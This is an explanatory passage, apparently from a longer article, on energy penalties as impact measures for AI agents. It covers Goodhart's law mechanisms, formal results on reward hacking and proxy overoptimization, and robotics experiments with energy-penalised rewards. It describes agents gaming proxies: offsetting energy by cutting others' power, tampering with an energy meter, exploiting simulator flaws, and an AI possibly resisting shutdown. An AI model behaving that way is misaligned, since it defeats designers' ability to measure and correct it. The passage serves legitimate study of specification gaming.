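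The commenter in the AGI safety FAQ thread took this to the extreme in what they offered as the funny one of their two objections. They argued that a penalty high enough to stop an AI from doing bad things would also stop it from doing anything except rushing to turn off the stars, because stars produce entropy for as long as they burn. The sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so with the same λ the agent would earn about 4 × 10²³ points for each second the sun was off. Speculative ideas for slowing a star down by removing some of its matter date back at least to 1985, but they are far beyond present technology. A household robot could already unplug a fridge, so that is a more immediate concern.

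The commenter's first fix was to stop giving credit for savings, so that the penalty never falls below zero. The robot then gains nothing by putting out a star for its own sake, but it can still use savings to offset the energy it uses. If it uses 10 kilojoules on the pond and switches off a lamp that would have used 10, the net change and the penalty are both zero. If it leaves the lamp on, the penalty is 10 points, so it has a reason to switch the lamp off even if somebody is using it.

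The agent can offset much larger plans in the same way. Flooding the house took 50 kilojoules, and unplugging one fridge for a day saves enough energy to offset 72 such floods. If offsets count, the penalty rules out a very large plan only when the agent cannot cut enough of other people's energy use to offset it.

A designer could respond by adding up the increases and ignoring the decreases, so that switching off the lamp no longer cancels the pumping. But this also ignores useful savings. If a robot takes over a job that its owner would have done with a less efficient machine, the measure counts all the energy the robot uses, even though total energy use falls. The designer also has to decide what counts as a separate increase. When the robot diverts electricity from a heater to its pump, the pump's use goes up but the household's total does not change.

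### What would have happened anyway

Both versions of the net change depend on the world's energy use under the null action, which nobody can measure. The null action also needs a definition, since it could mean that the robot stands still, is switched off, or was never built.

The count also depends on how people would react if the robot stood still. Its owner might fill the pond with an old pump that uses 15 kilojoules, in which case the robot's 10 kilojoules count as a saving of 5. If the comparison assumes that the owner would leave the pond empty, the same 10 kilojoules count as an increase of 10. Designers of impact measures face a similar choice of baseline.

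The comparison is harder still when others can predict what the agent will do. Suppose an electricity company starts up a generator at dawn because it expects the robot to begin a large job at nine. If the null action changes only what the robot does at nine, the fuel burned since dawn is the same in both cases and doesn't count against the robot. If the company would also have predicted the robot's inaction, it wouldn't have started the generator, so the fuel does count, even though the physical facts are the same.

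A computer program calculates its action from its inputs, so asking what would have happened if the same program had chosen differently on the same inputs is a little like asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54. Researchers call such suppositions logical counterfactuals. The commenter in the FAQ thread described them as an unsolved problem, or one whose solution seems to require subjective choices that match those people would make. An energy penalty was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

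### Loopholes or the whole future

Users in the Oracle thread were pessimistic about all simple definitions of energy use. One reply to the 100 kilowatt-hour condition pointed out that energy is never created or destroyed and tends to spread in every direction, so designers have to be very careful in deciding what counts as consumed. Getting this right might be as hard as the general problem of making an AI friendly to people.

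One user thought that measuring entropy instead would not solve the problem, because every simple rule either leaves trivial loopholes or makes the AI responsible for a large share of the energy or entropy in its future light cone. (An agent's future light cone is every place and time that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light.) The total counted against the AI would then be enormous and would have no meaningful connection with the harm it could do.

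*Low impact* explains why such an enormous penalty can be useless. Even twitching a thumb sends out tiny gravitational ripples that eventually affect atoms on the other side of the galaxy, so every act has some effect on every future event. If every act gets the maximum penalty, the penalty cannot affect which one the agent chooses. For example, subtracting a trillion points from every plan for moving the box still leaves the plan that causes the flood one point ahead. If doing nothing is exempt from the penalty, the agent will choose that instead.

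The argument rests on repeated failures rather than a proof, and the person who made it did not claim to know enough to find a way around the problem. It also covers only simple rules. A more complicated rule might track the agent's effects for a week and ignore any that are too faint to notice, but the agent could then hire a contractor to start on the eighth day without affecting its score.

### What a designer can meter

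Designers can still limit the energy that passes through equipment they control. A robot with a 50-kilojoule battery and no way to recharge it stops when the battery is flat, even if it has falsified the battery reading. Like any energy budget, though, this limit gives the robot no reason to save energy before then.

For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is a compute allowance, which limits its processor time or the number of operations it may carry out. Such an allowance also limits energy, but the energy needed for a given amount of computing falls as hardware improves. It can fall further, because present computers use far more than the minimum set by Landauer's principle, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased at room temperature. A designer who wants to limit computation should therefore count operations instead of joules.

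A user in the Oracle thread doubted that anyone could enforce even a limit of this kind. Checking that the machine has stayed within its limit also takes resources, and so does checking the check, which seemed to require an infinite series of restrictions. Another user answered that for many search methods, the maximum resource use is easy to calculate in advance. If a program can examine at most a million options, and examining each one takes at most a known amount of resources, nobody needs to monitor the search to know the most it can use.

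Neither a battery nor a compute allowance covers what happens elsewhere. The robot can still push a vase off a shelf or email the contractor, and a software agent can rent computers on somebody else's account. Users in another LessWrong discussion of Oracles therefore combined an energy allowance with other restrictions. The Oracle's utility would depend only on the next hour, and its answer would be limited to a fixed number of bits. It would also lose utility for influencing anything outside a set boundary during that hour, except through its answer, its allotted energy and a little stray radiation.

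In this design, the boundary discourages the Oracle from getting others to do its work, while the energy allowance limits only the energy the Oracle uses itself. The answer still has to cross the boundary for the Oracle to be useful. If the answer is a plan for a new power station and people build it, the energy they use does not count against the Oracle's allowance.

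## Why does a proxy part from its goal as it is optimised harder?

Even if a designer could measure energy use perfectly, it would still be only a proxy for the damage they want to reduce. Plans that use less energy may usually do less damage, but the plan the agent chooses may be an exception, because the agent picks the plan with the best score rather than one at random. Anything that improves a plan's score without making it safer makes the agent more likely to pick it.

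Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy weakens its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These mechanisms often occur together, and all four can affect an energy penalty.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from the imperfect fit between proxy and goal. A robot may use little energy because it moves few objects, which also limits the damage it can do, or because the floor is smooth, which doesn't. The plan with the lowest energy use in a long list has probably benefited from both, so it looks safer than it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller players may be better on average, but the tallest player available is unlikely to be the best.

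Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy outside the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose a designer has watched a robot do household jobs that took between 100 and a million joules, and noticed that the jobs that used more energy disturbed more. An agent looking for the plan that uses the least energy may go well below 100 joules, where it mostly presses buttons, opens latches and sends messages. The designer's observations don't show how much harm those acts do. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so that the relationship between its readings and storm damage changes in a gale. The same problem can arise even if the underlying process doesn't change, when the designer has fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder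 to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be sharp.

Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on the proxy fails to advance the goal. Energy use and harm are correlated largely because both depend on how much the robot does. Moving fewer boxes reduces both the energy the robot uses and its chances of breaking something. A lighter arm reduces the energy used per box but leaves the chances of an accident about the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same pattern in language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

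Cutting activity does reduce harm, but even this makes energy a less useful guide to the harm that remains. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, pupils' results on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains this general skill, results on one test become a poorer guide to results on the other. Similarly, once a robot makes only the movements it needs, the remaining differences in energy between its plans come from things like friction, which have little to do with harm.

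Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Suppose a robot compares plans from several software firms and buys the one with the lowest forecast energy use. A firm that leaves a contractor's diesel out of its forecast will sell more plans than a firm that includes it. The agent can also be the adversary itself, for example by tampering with its energy meter.

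### When the errors are ordinary

The regressional case is simple enough to work out in numbers. Give every possible plan a proxy score for how little energy it uses and a goal value for how little harm it does. Measure both in standard deviations from the average plan (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), and suppose that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Let the correlation between them be 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among plans with the same proxy score,

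average goal value = 0.6 × proxy score

An agent that compares 100 random plans and takes the highest-scoring one can expect a proxy score of about 2.5 and a goal value of about 1.5. If it compares 10,000 plans, it can expect about 3.9 and 2.3. The extra search makes the chosen plan safer, but it also widens the gap between proxy score and goal value from 1.0 to 1.5, so a designer who takes the score at face value overestimates the plan's safety by more. These figures are averages, and about 4% of the time the highest-scoring of 100 plans does more harm than an ordinary plan.

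*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since the designer can "just use Bayes", meaning Bayes' rule for combining evidence with prior knowledge. In this example, the designer multiplies each score by 0.6 to get the expected goal value. If all the scores are equally reliable, the correction lowers the designer's expectations but doesn't change which plan ranks first. It can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. A plan with a score of 2.0, of a kind for which the correlation is 0.9, has an expected goal value of 1.8. A plan with a score of 2.5, of a kind for which the correlation is 0.6, ranks lower because its expected goal value is 1.5.

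So in this case harder optimisation never does harm on average, although the gains get smaller. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar result by treating the proxy as the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is merely useless, and strong when it does harm. Which applies depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

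### When a few errors are enormous

Large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed one they are uncommon but can be huge, like the losses from earthquakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what this does to selection. Let V be the true value of an option and X the error, so that the proxy is X + V, and consider only options whose proxy score is at least some threshold t. Under certain conditions, as t grows,

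average of V among the selected options → average of V among all options

The theorem requires the error X and the option's true value V to be independent, and V to have a finite average. When two errors add up to something very large, it must almost always be because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. Extreme values of V must also be rarer than extreme values of X by a wide enough margin. Under these conditions, an option with an extremely high score almost certainly owes it to the error, which is unrelated to how good the option is, so the strictest selection does no better than picking an option at random.

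The gain from selection can appear and then vanish. Suppose the proxy measures harmlessness perfectly for 999 plans in 1,000 but overstates it by thousands of points for the remaining one, with the size of the error varying from one such plan to the next. The table compares this proxy with the one from the previous example.

| Plans compared | Proxy score of the winner (correlation 0.6) | Goal value of the winner (correlation 0.6) | Goal value of the winner (rare huge errors) |
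|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | about 0 |

The nearly perfect proxy does better when the agent chooses among up to 100 plans, because the agent will probably not come across a faulty score. Among 10,000 plans, about ten have faulty scores, and the agent picks the one with the largest error. A designer who had tested the proxy on a few dozen plans would have had good reason to trust it.

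El-Mhamdi and Hoang give rough limits on how selective a decision-maker should be. If the proxy's errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half of options can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their formula for normal errors allows much narrower selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the proxy remains useful for distinguishing between options down to roughly the best one in 50 billion.

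Kwa and colleagues also have a result about penalties. A common way of training language models is to build a reward model from people's ratings and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original language model's behaviour:

score = reward − β × departure from the original behaviour

The weight β corresponds to λ in an energy penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some ways of behaving earn arbitrarily high reward at almost no penalty, without improving true value. The model could behave as before in almost every run but, very rarely, produce an output that the reward model scores far too highly. An output that earns a million undeserved points once in 10,000 runs adds 100 points to the average. Similarly, an energy penalty does not protect against an act that uses little energy and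 occasionally earns an enormous undeserved reward.

Energy savings can themselves produce such errors, depending on how the designer counts them. If the designer meters only the robot, the savings are limited, because its consumption can't fall below zero. When a job normally takes 100 joules, no plan can save more than 100. But if the designer also gives credit for other people's savings, cutting the power to a steelworks saves billions of joules, and an agent that compares enough plans will find that option. Counting any net saving as zero removes these extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues note more generally that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic effect, but that a bound can cause its own problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, an agent that trades shares under a capped reward has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

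Light-tailed errors, which become rapidly less likely as they get larger, are much less dangerous. If they are also independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the goal without limit. The scores of two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Independence is harder to defend. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, only options of middling value can have any error, so the highest scores come from middling options and stricter selection soon stops improving the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the worst options have the largest errors and optimising the proxy drives the goal down without limit.

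An energy penalty's errors clearly depend on the kind of plan, because energy use tracks the harm done by demolition much better than the harm done by typing commands. An agent that searches for very low energy use will mostly find the kinds of plans for which energy is the least reliable measure of harm.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any error in what it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that perfectly measures some of the things people value and ignores the rest. In their model, the world has several attributes, each with a lowest possible level, and people are better off with more of each. A shared limit, such as time or money, stops anyone from having as much as they like of everything. A robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends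 content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises for a while and then falls, as the system takes resources from variety and well-being.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the shared resource without affecting the proxy. The robot could then use that resource to raise an attribute the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

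This doesn't yet prove that people end up worse off. In an example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, happiness x and beauty y are both at least 0, their total is what matters, and they share the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The total is highest, at about 6.64, when there is about 3.32 of each. A robot that counts only happiness raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of 3 of each, which totals 6, but better than a starting point of 2 of each, which totals 4.

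How bad things can get depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If beauty could drop to −10, the robot would gain less than 0.1 of happiness by lowering it that far, and the total would end up near −5.7. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises this. It applies when changing the attributes far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or pushes utility below any given level. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less value as it grows while taking no fewer resources to increase. Then, for any level of utility, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below that level, provided some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

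A robot with an energy penalty optimises two attributes, its task and the energy it saves. Its objective omits the condition of the vase, how quiet the house is, whether the drawers are tidy and whether a backup exists. Many of these compete with saving energy, because taking care often uses energy. A robot with a full battery and no penalty gains nothing by skipping the backup, but the penalty makes every joule it saves by taking less care worth λ points. The penalty therefore creates some of the competition that the theorem requires.

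The theorem does not apply to attributes that the robot can preserve without using extra energy, such as pedestrian safety when driving slowly also saves fuel. An attribute's lower limit also matters. A designer may be able to accept a broken vase, which is the worst that can happen to it, but not the destruction of medical records or the death of a pedestrian.

Rewarding an agent for saving energy creates another risk, because saving energy is only a means to the designer's real aim. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a simple example that a small reward for a means can keep an agent from ever pursuing the end. In the example, the agent tries to get the highest average reward over time. Reaching the real goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose each success is worth 1,000 points and takes 100,000 steps,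 an average of 0.01 points per step. An extra 0.02 points for each step spent at a useful halfway stage is then enough to keep the agent there for good. A robot that earned 0.02 points per step for keeping a neighbour's lamp switched off would get stuck in the same way.

### Protecting the omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some remedies work within their model. The simplest is to make the robot hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level. If the proxy assigns the counted attributes the same value that people would, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. Researchers who design impact measures are attempting something similar. The energy-penalised robot would have to keep the vase whole, the drawers in order and the neighbour's lamp on. It could then save as much energy as possible, but something other than the energy penalty would have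 to make it preserve those things.

Another remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot may wreck an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain, a person can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its gains require. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the shared limit it takes up. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, an efficient robot is sure to increase utility as long as it stays close to the present state, so the person must change the proxy before the robot moves too far. For example, a designer might penalise energy use while floods are the main worry, then switch to counting breakages once the floods have stopped.

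Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If at each stage the robot trades off only the most and least sensitive attributes and leaves everything else unchanged, the world approaches the best attainable state. The proof requires some assumptions about diminishing returns.

Neth objects that the method requires someone to measure every attribute at some point and to know how much each one matters. People use proxies because they cannot do this. But he accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy sometimes helps, and notes that machine-learning researchers also guard against errors by using several proxies at once. Adding meters for noise and water use would make the energy penalty harder to exploit, but none of the three measures would detect a deleted photograph.

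### Why unhackable proxies are rare

A designer might hope to find a simple proxy that never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalise this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if an agent could switch from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another with higher expected proxy reward but lower expected true reward. If no such switch exists, the proxy is unhackable.

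In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no change that raises the proxy score leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly, a designer can omit details only if together they matter no more than any single detail that the proxy includes.

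The energy penalty fails this test in the box-moving example because walking through the vase scored higher than walking round it at every positive λ, and one such pair of policies is enough to fail. No choice of weight could have made the score unhackable, because at λ = 0, where there is no penalty, the flood scored highest.

Skalse and colleagues then prove a much more general result. If the agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A proxy that ranks all policies correctly is no simpler than the true reward for this purpose, and a constant proxy gives the agent no guidance.

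Letting an agent choose between plans at random can make a proxy misleading, as an invented example shows. Plan A is safe and uses little energy, plan B is safe but uses more, and plan C uses as much energy as B and does serious damage. Their true rewards are 10, 9 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 10, 5 and 5. If the agent must pick one plan outright, the proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one, although it scores B and C equally. But an agent that follows A one time in ten and C otherwise has an expected proxy reward of 5.5, which is higher than the 5 for B, while its expected true reward is only 1, compared with 9 for B.

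If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, at least some of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Limiting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum, or to almost deterministic ones, doesn't make such a proxy possible. The finite-set theorem doesn't provide a way to find a convenient proxy, and it gives no reason to think that energy would qualify.

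Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing proxy as hackable if some policy with a poor dishwashing score would solve climate change, even though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked, because the agent may not find the policies that exploit it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, under which a proxy is hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse than a chosen reference policy.

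### The case for using proxies anyway

*Against Proxy Optimization* grants that proxies have advantages. Nobody can write down everything that matters about health or education, and a decision-maker with a rough measure is often better off than one with none. Neth suggests weighing the utility lost by using a proxy against the utility lost by doing without it. The ideal loss is the utility of the best attainable state minus the utility of the state that is best for the proxy. In his example of happiness and beauty, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If discovering and pursuing the true utility would use up more than 2.4 units of utility, the proxy is the better choice. An electricity meter costs almost nothing, but the robot that breaks the vase leaves its designer 50 points worse off than if it had walked carefully, so by the same reasoning a perfect way of measuring damage would be worth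 up to 50 points.

What he calls the actual loss compares the result of optimising the proxy with the present state. It is about 1.75 if the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, and −0.25, a gain, if it starts with 2 of each. Someone in a bad enough position can therefore benefit from a crude proxy, even one optimised as far as possible.

Neth also thinks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem uses the wrong condition. It assumes there is no limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy can surely do harm even if there is one. Even when this condition holds, the theorem implies a loss only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every attainable state in which it reaches that minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first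 theorem, this condition implies that a robot that optimises the proxy completely leaves people worse off than before.

Whether Actual Balance holds for an energy penalty depends on where the agent works. It is plausible in an office that keeps the only copy of its clients' records, because no amount of saved electricity would make up for losing them. It is less plausible in an empty warehouse, where the worst the robot can do is scuff the floor. In either place, the result applies only to the long run. It does not predict how long a proxy will remain useful, and a robot that does its job and stops may never reach the harmful stage.

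Other writers doubt that failure depends on the proxy alone. Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, an article on the phenomenon in neuroscience, economics and ecology. One published reply, *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (2024), argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how much of the system the observer considers. For example, a robot that runs on a neighbour's electricity succeeds if the observer considers only its owner's bill. This is a fair warning against calling every divergence a failure, but it doesn't help a designer who already knows that the effect on the neighbour matters.

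Neth argues that requiring an agent only to be consistent, instead of constructing a proxy for it, would not avoid the problem. The proposal draws on a result in decision theory: anyone whose preferences meet certain rules of consistency behaves as if they were maximising some utility function. But consistency doesn't limit what the agent wants, he argues, so a perfectly consistent AI could still kill everyone.

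He has more sympathy for what he calls "chill optimization", in which people optimise the best proxy they have and stop when things get worse. They don't have to measure every attribute, only notice whether things are getting better or worse. Even this can be hard, because harm may take time to appear or may have some other cause, and an AI system may resist being switched off. With the energy penalty, for example, a designer sees the lower electricity bill at the end of the month, but may not discover that the robot has stopped making backups until a disk fails.

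### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A proxy is safest when the agent chooses from a short list of plans that someone has checked. If a designer has removed the route through the vase, the robot can take whichever remaining route uses the least energy. The checking makes that choice safe, while the energy penalty only saves electricity.

A high correlation between proxy and goal is not enough in an open-ended search, because it describes only the plans somebody has observed. The designer also needs a reason to believe that very large errors are impossible, or so rare that the agent won't find one. Testing more ordinary plans is a slow way to learn this. In the example with one faulty score per 1,000 plans, a designer who tested 100 plans would have a 90% chance of seeing no fault. Searching deliberately for faults, at least as hard as the agent will, is more useful.

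A proxy remains safe under harder optimisation only if the agent can't affect the things it omits, their loss would matter little, or damaging them wouldn't improve the score. A small floor-cleaning robot in a bare room and a pump in a sealed tank both meet this condition, so penalising their energy use will probably reduce it without causing harm. A software agent with access to a company's files does not, because it can destroy almost any of them with a few joules. Its designer would have to protect the files separately or limit how hard the agent searches for a better score.

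## What have experiments found when proxies are optimised hard?

Engineers have trained walking robots with energy penalties for years, to get longer battery life and smoother movement rather than to prevent side effects. But the robots learn from a score with the same form as the one in the cauldron example, so they show how a real learning system behaves when using energy lowers its score. Most of the evidence on what happens as optimisation pressure rises comes from other proxies, such as computer models of human approval.

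### Walking robots that save energy

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot in simulation and ran it on real ground. Its reward had three parts: a penalty for missing the target speed or veering off course, a bonus for staying upright, and a penalty of 0.04 points for each watt of mechanical power in its joints. The researchers did not tell the robot how to move its legs. It learned to walk with a target of 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9, and bounce along at 1.5. Sheep and horses change gait with speed in roughly the same way.

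In simulation, the robot used 65% less energy per metre when walking than a standard controller with pre-set gaits, 47% less when trotting and 3% less when bouncing. The standard controller did not directly optimise energy use, which makes it easier to beat. Removing the energy penalty is a better test. Robots trained without it tapped their feet very rapidly, which can burn out the motors, and one fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds.

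During training, the energy penalty also reduced foot slip, high torque and fast joint movements, which other designers often penalise separately but Fu and colleagues left out of the reward. This supports the intuition behind the energy proposal, since a robot that saves energy drops many movements its task doesn't need. However, these were all wasteful movements of the robot's own body, so the result doesn't show whether an energy penalty would prevent harmful acts that use little energy.

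Early in training, the robot learned to stand still, and only later to move. This was because Fu and colleagues set the bonus for staying upright equal to the penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot scored about 0 and used hardly any energy. By a rough calculation from their figures, the finished walking gait scored about 6.6 points. The energy penalty would have had to be about 16 times larger for standing still to score more than that gait.

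### When energy counts for too much

Other teams have raised the weight on saving energy until the robot stopped performing its task. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, rewarded a four-legged robot for using little energy per metre. With a weight of 0, the robot bounced at every speed. With a weight of 1, it walked or trotted depending on the speed. With a weight of 1.5, it stopped moving when told to go faster than 1.9 metres per second.

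Penalising energy use more heavily can at first reduce performance only slightly. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a heavier penalty cut power use by more than 30% and made the robot's speed slightly less accurate. But the weight at which the penalty starts to cause trouble varies from task to task. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated dog told to run did well with a weight of 0.01 but crawled with a weight of 0.1. The higher weight worked well when the dog only had to walk, and for a humanoid robot learning to sit.

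Peri and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a weight. At each training step, their method computes one adjustment that would raise the task reward and another that would lower energy use, then removes from the energy adjustment any part that would change the task reward. For example, if the task adjustment points east and the energy adjustment points north-west, training keeps only the northward part of the energy adjustment. This cut the simulated robots' energy use by 64% on average while keeping task performance about the same.

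The method stops the energy penalty from interfering with the task but doesn't protect anything the task reward leaves out, so the robot in the box-moving example would still go through the vase.

Setting an energy budget also avoids having to guess the weight. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tried fixed weights between 0.001 and 0.1 for a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall. Low weights saved no energy, and high ones made the robot prone to falling. They then set a limit of 60 joules for 24 seconds of slow walking and let training adjust the weight, λ, raising it whenever the robot exceeded the limit. On the physical robot, average motor power was 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 9.1 for a controller that plans from a model of the robot.

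Huang and colleagues argue that a limit in joules is easier to choose than a weight because it has a physical meaning. They also knew that an ordinary trained robot used about 100 joules for the same walk, which gave them a good starting point. A designer who gives an agent an unfamiliar job would not have such a figure to start from.

In all these studies, an excessive penalty is easy to notice because the robot crawls, falls or stands still. The robot that breaks the vase delivers its box on time and uses little energy, so the designer would see nothing wrong in its score.

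### A robot that exploited its simulator

An energy penalty does not prevent reward hacking either. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained a four-legged robot to cross rough ground with an energy penalty, limits on what its joints could do, and a map of the surrounding terrain. They then removed each of the three in turn. The table shows the energy used per unit of weight and distance on flat ground, a score for the difficulty of the terrain the robot mastered, and how often it exceeded the hardware limit it broke most.

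| Training | Energy per unit of weight and distance | Terrain score | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three aids | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
| No energy penalty | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| No hardware limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| No terrain map | too little walking to measure | 1.4 | 1.4% |

With all three aids, the penalty cut energy use by 76% but somewhat reduced the robot's ability on difficult ground. Without the hardware limits, the energy penalty did not stop the robot from finding movements that worked only because the simulator was inaccurate, and that a real robot could not safely make. On the flat-ground test, this robot even used more energy than the one trained with no energy penalty.

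Kordos and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for exceeding its hardware limits, instead of using a rule that could end an attempt early when it did so. With the penalties, the robot broke the torque limit about 15 times as often. The result comes from one robot and one set of weights, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on penalties when a firm limit is available.

The terrain map matters because a robot saves energy by lifting its feet less, which makes it more likely to hit things. The robot with a map raised its feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground. The one without a map kept a front leg stretched out to feel its way and made little progress. A robot can therefore learn to use extra energy to avoid an obstacle, provided that it can see the obstacle and that hitting it lowers the robot's reward. Tripping over a step lowers the reward because it slows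 the robot down, but knocking over a vase may not affect the reward.

### Did anyone measure damage to the surroundings?

None of these studies counted broken objects or any other harm to the robot's surroundings, and no published experiment appears to have tested an energy penalty as a general protection against side effects. Peri and colleagues measured torque and battery current, though they mention that high-energy movements can endanger a robot's surroundings. Liang and colleagues found that an energy penalty is usually not enough to produce proper behaviour, and added separate penalties for events such as knocking a limb against the ground.

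A few measurements relate indirectly to side effects. In simulation, Kordos and colleagues found that a robot trained without an energy penalty hit the ground with peak forces about 35% higher than one trained with the penalty. Huang and colleagues measured lower knee torque and less body shaking in their energy-limited humanoid, and inferred that it stepped more lightly. Lighter steps presumably do less damage to floors, but neither study checked this.

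The energy figures in these experiments are themselves proxies. Most teams estimate energy use by multiplying a joint's torque by its speed, which gives zero for a motor holding a heavy load in place, even though the motor is drawing current. Peri and colleagues therefore penalised torque alone. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a humanoid penalised for the work its motors put in but not for the work they absorb when braking. Combined with training on a tilted surface, this penalty gave the lowest energy use at every speed. Almost all of the reduction came from the work put in, while the braking work stayed about the same.

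Engineers who want to protect people and objects near a robot often use an energy tank, a number in the control software that limits the energy the robot can pass to whatever it touches. The number starts at a chosen value and falls as the robot does work on its surroundings. When it reaches zero, the robot can no longer push. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, by Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), combines a tank with a power limit for a robot arm that pushes boxes and slides a tool through a maze. If the limit is 5 watts and the learned policy issues a command that would deliver 20, the software scales the command down to a quarter.

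According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits for robots that work near people, the tank limits the energy exchanged whether or not a learned policy is in control. This is a firmer guarantee than a penalty, because the agent cannot exceed the limit however much task reward it would gain. The tank helps prevent harms that depend on force, such as bruising somebody's arm, but a tank that allows the robot to push boxes will also allow it to push a vase off a shelf.

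### The rise and fall of a learned reward

Nobody has plotted harm against energy savings as an agent optimises harder. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* contains the best curves of this kind, which come from language models. Measuring the gap between a proxy and real human judgement would require a huge number of human ratings, so the experimenters instead treated the scores of one "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained other reward models to imitate it from 90,000 examples, used those as proxies to improve a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored the results with the gold model.

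As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The experimenters measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, reinforcement learning gave

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

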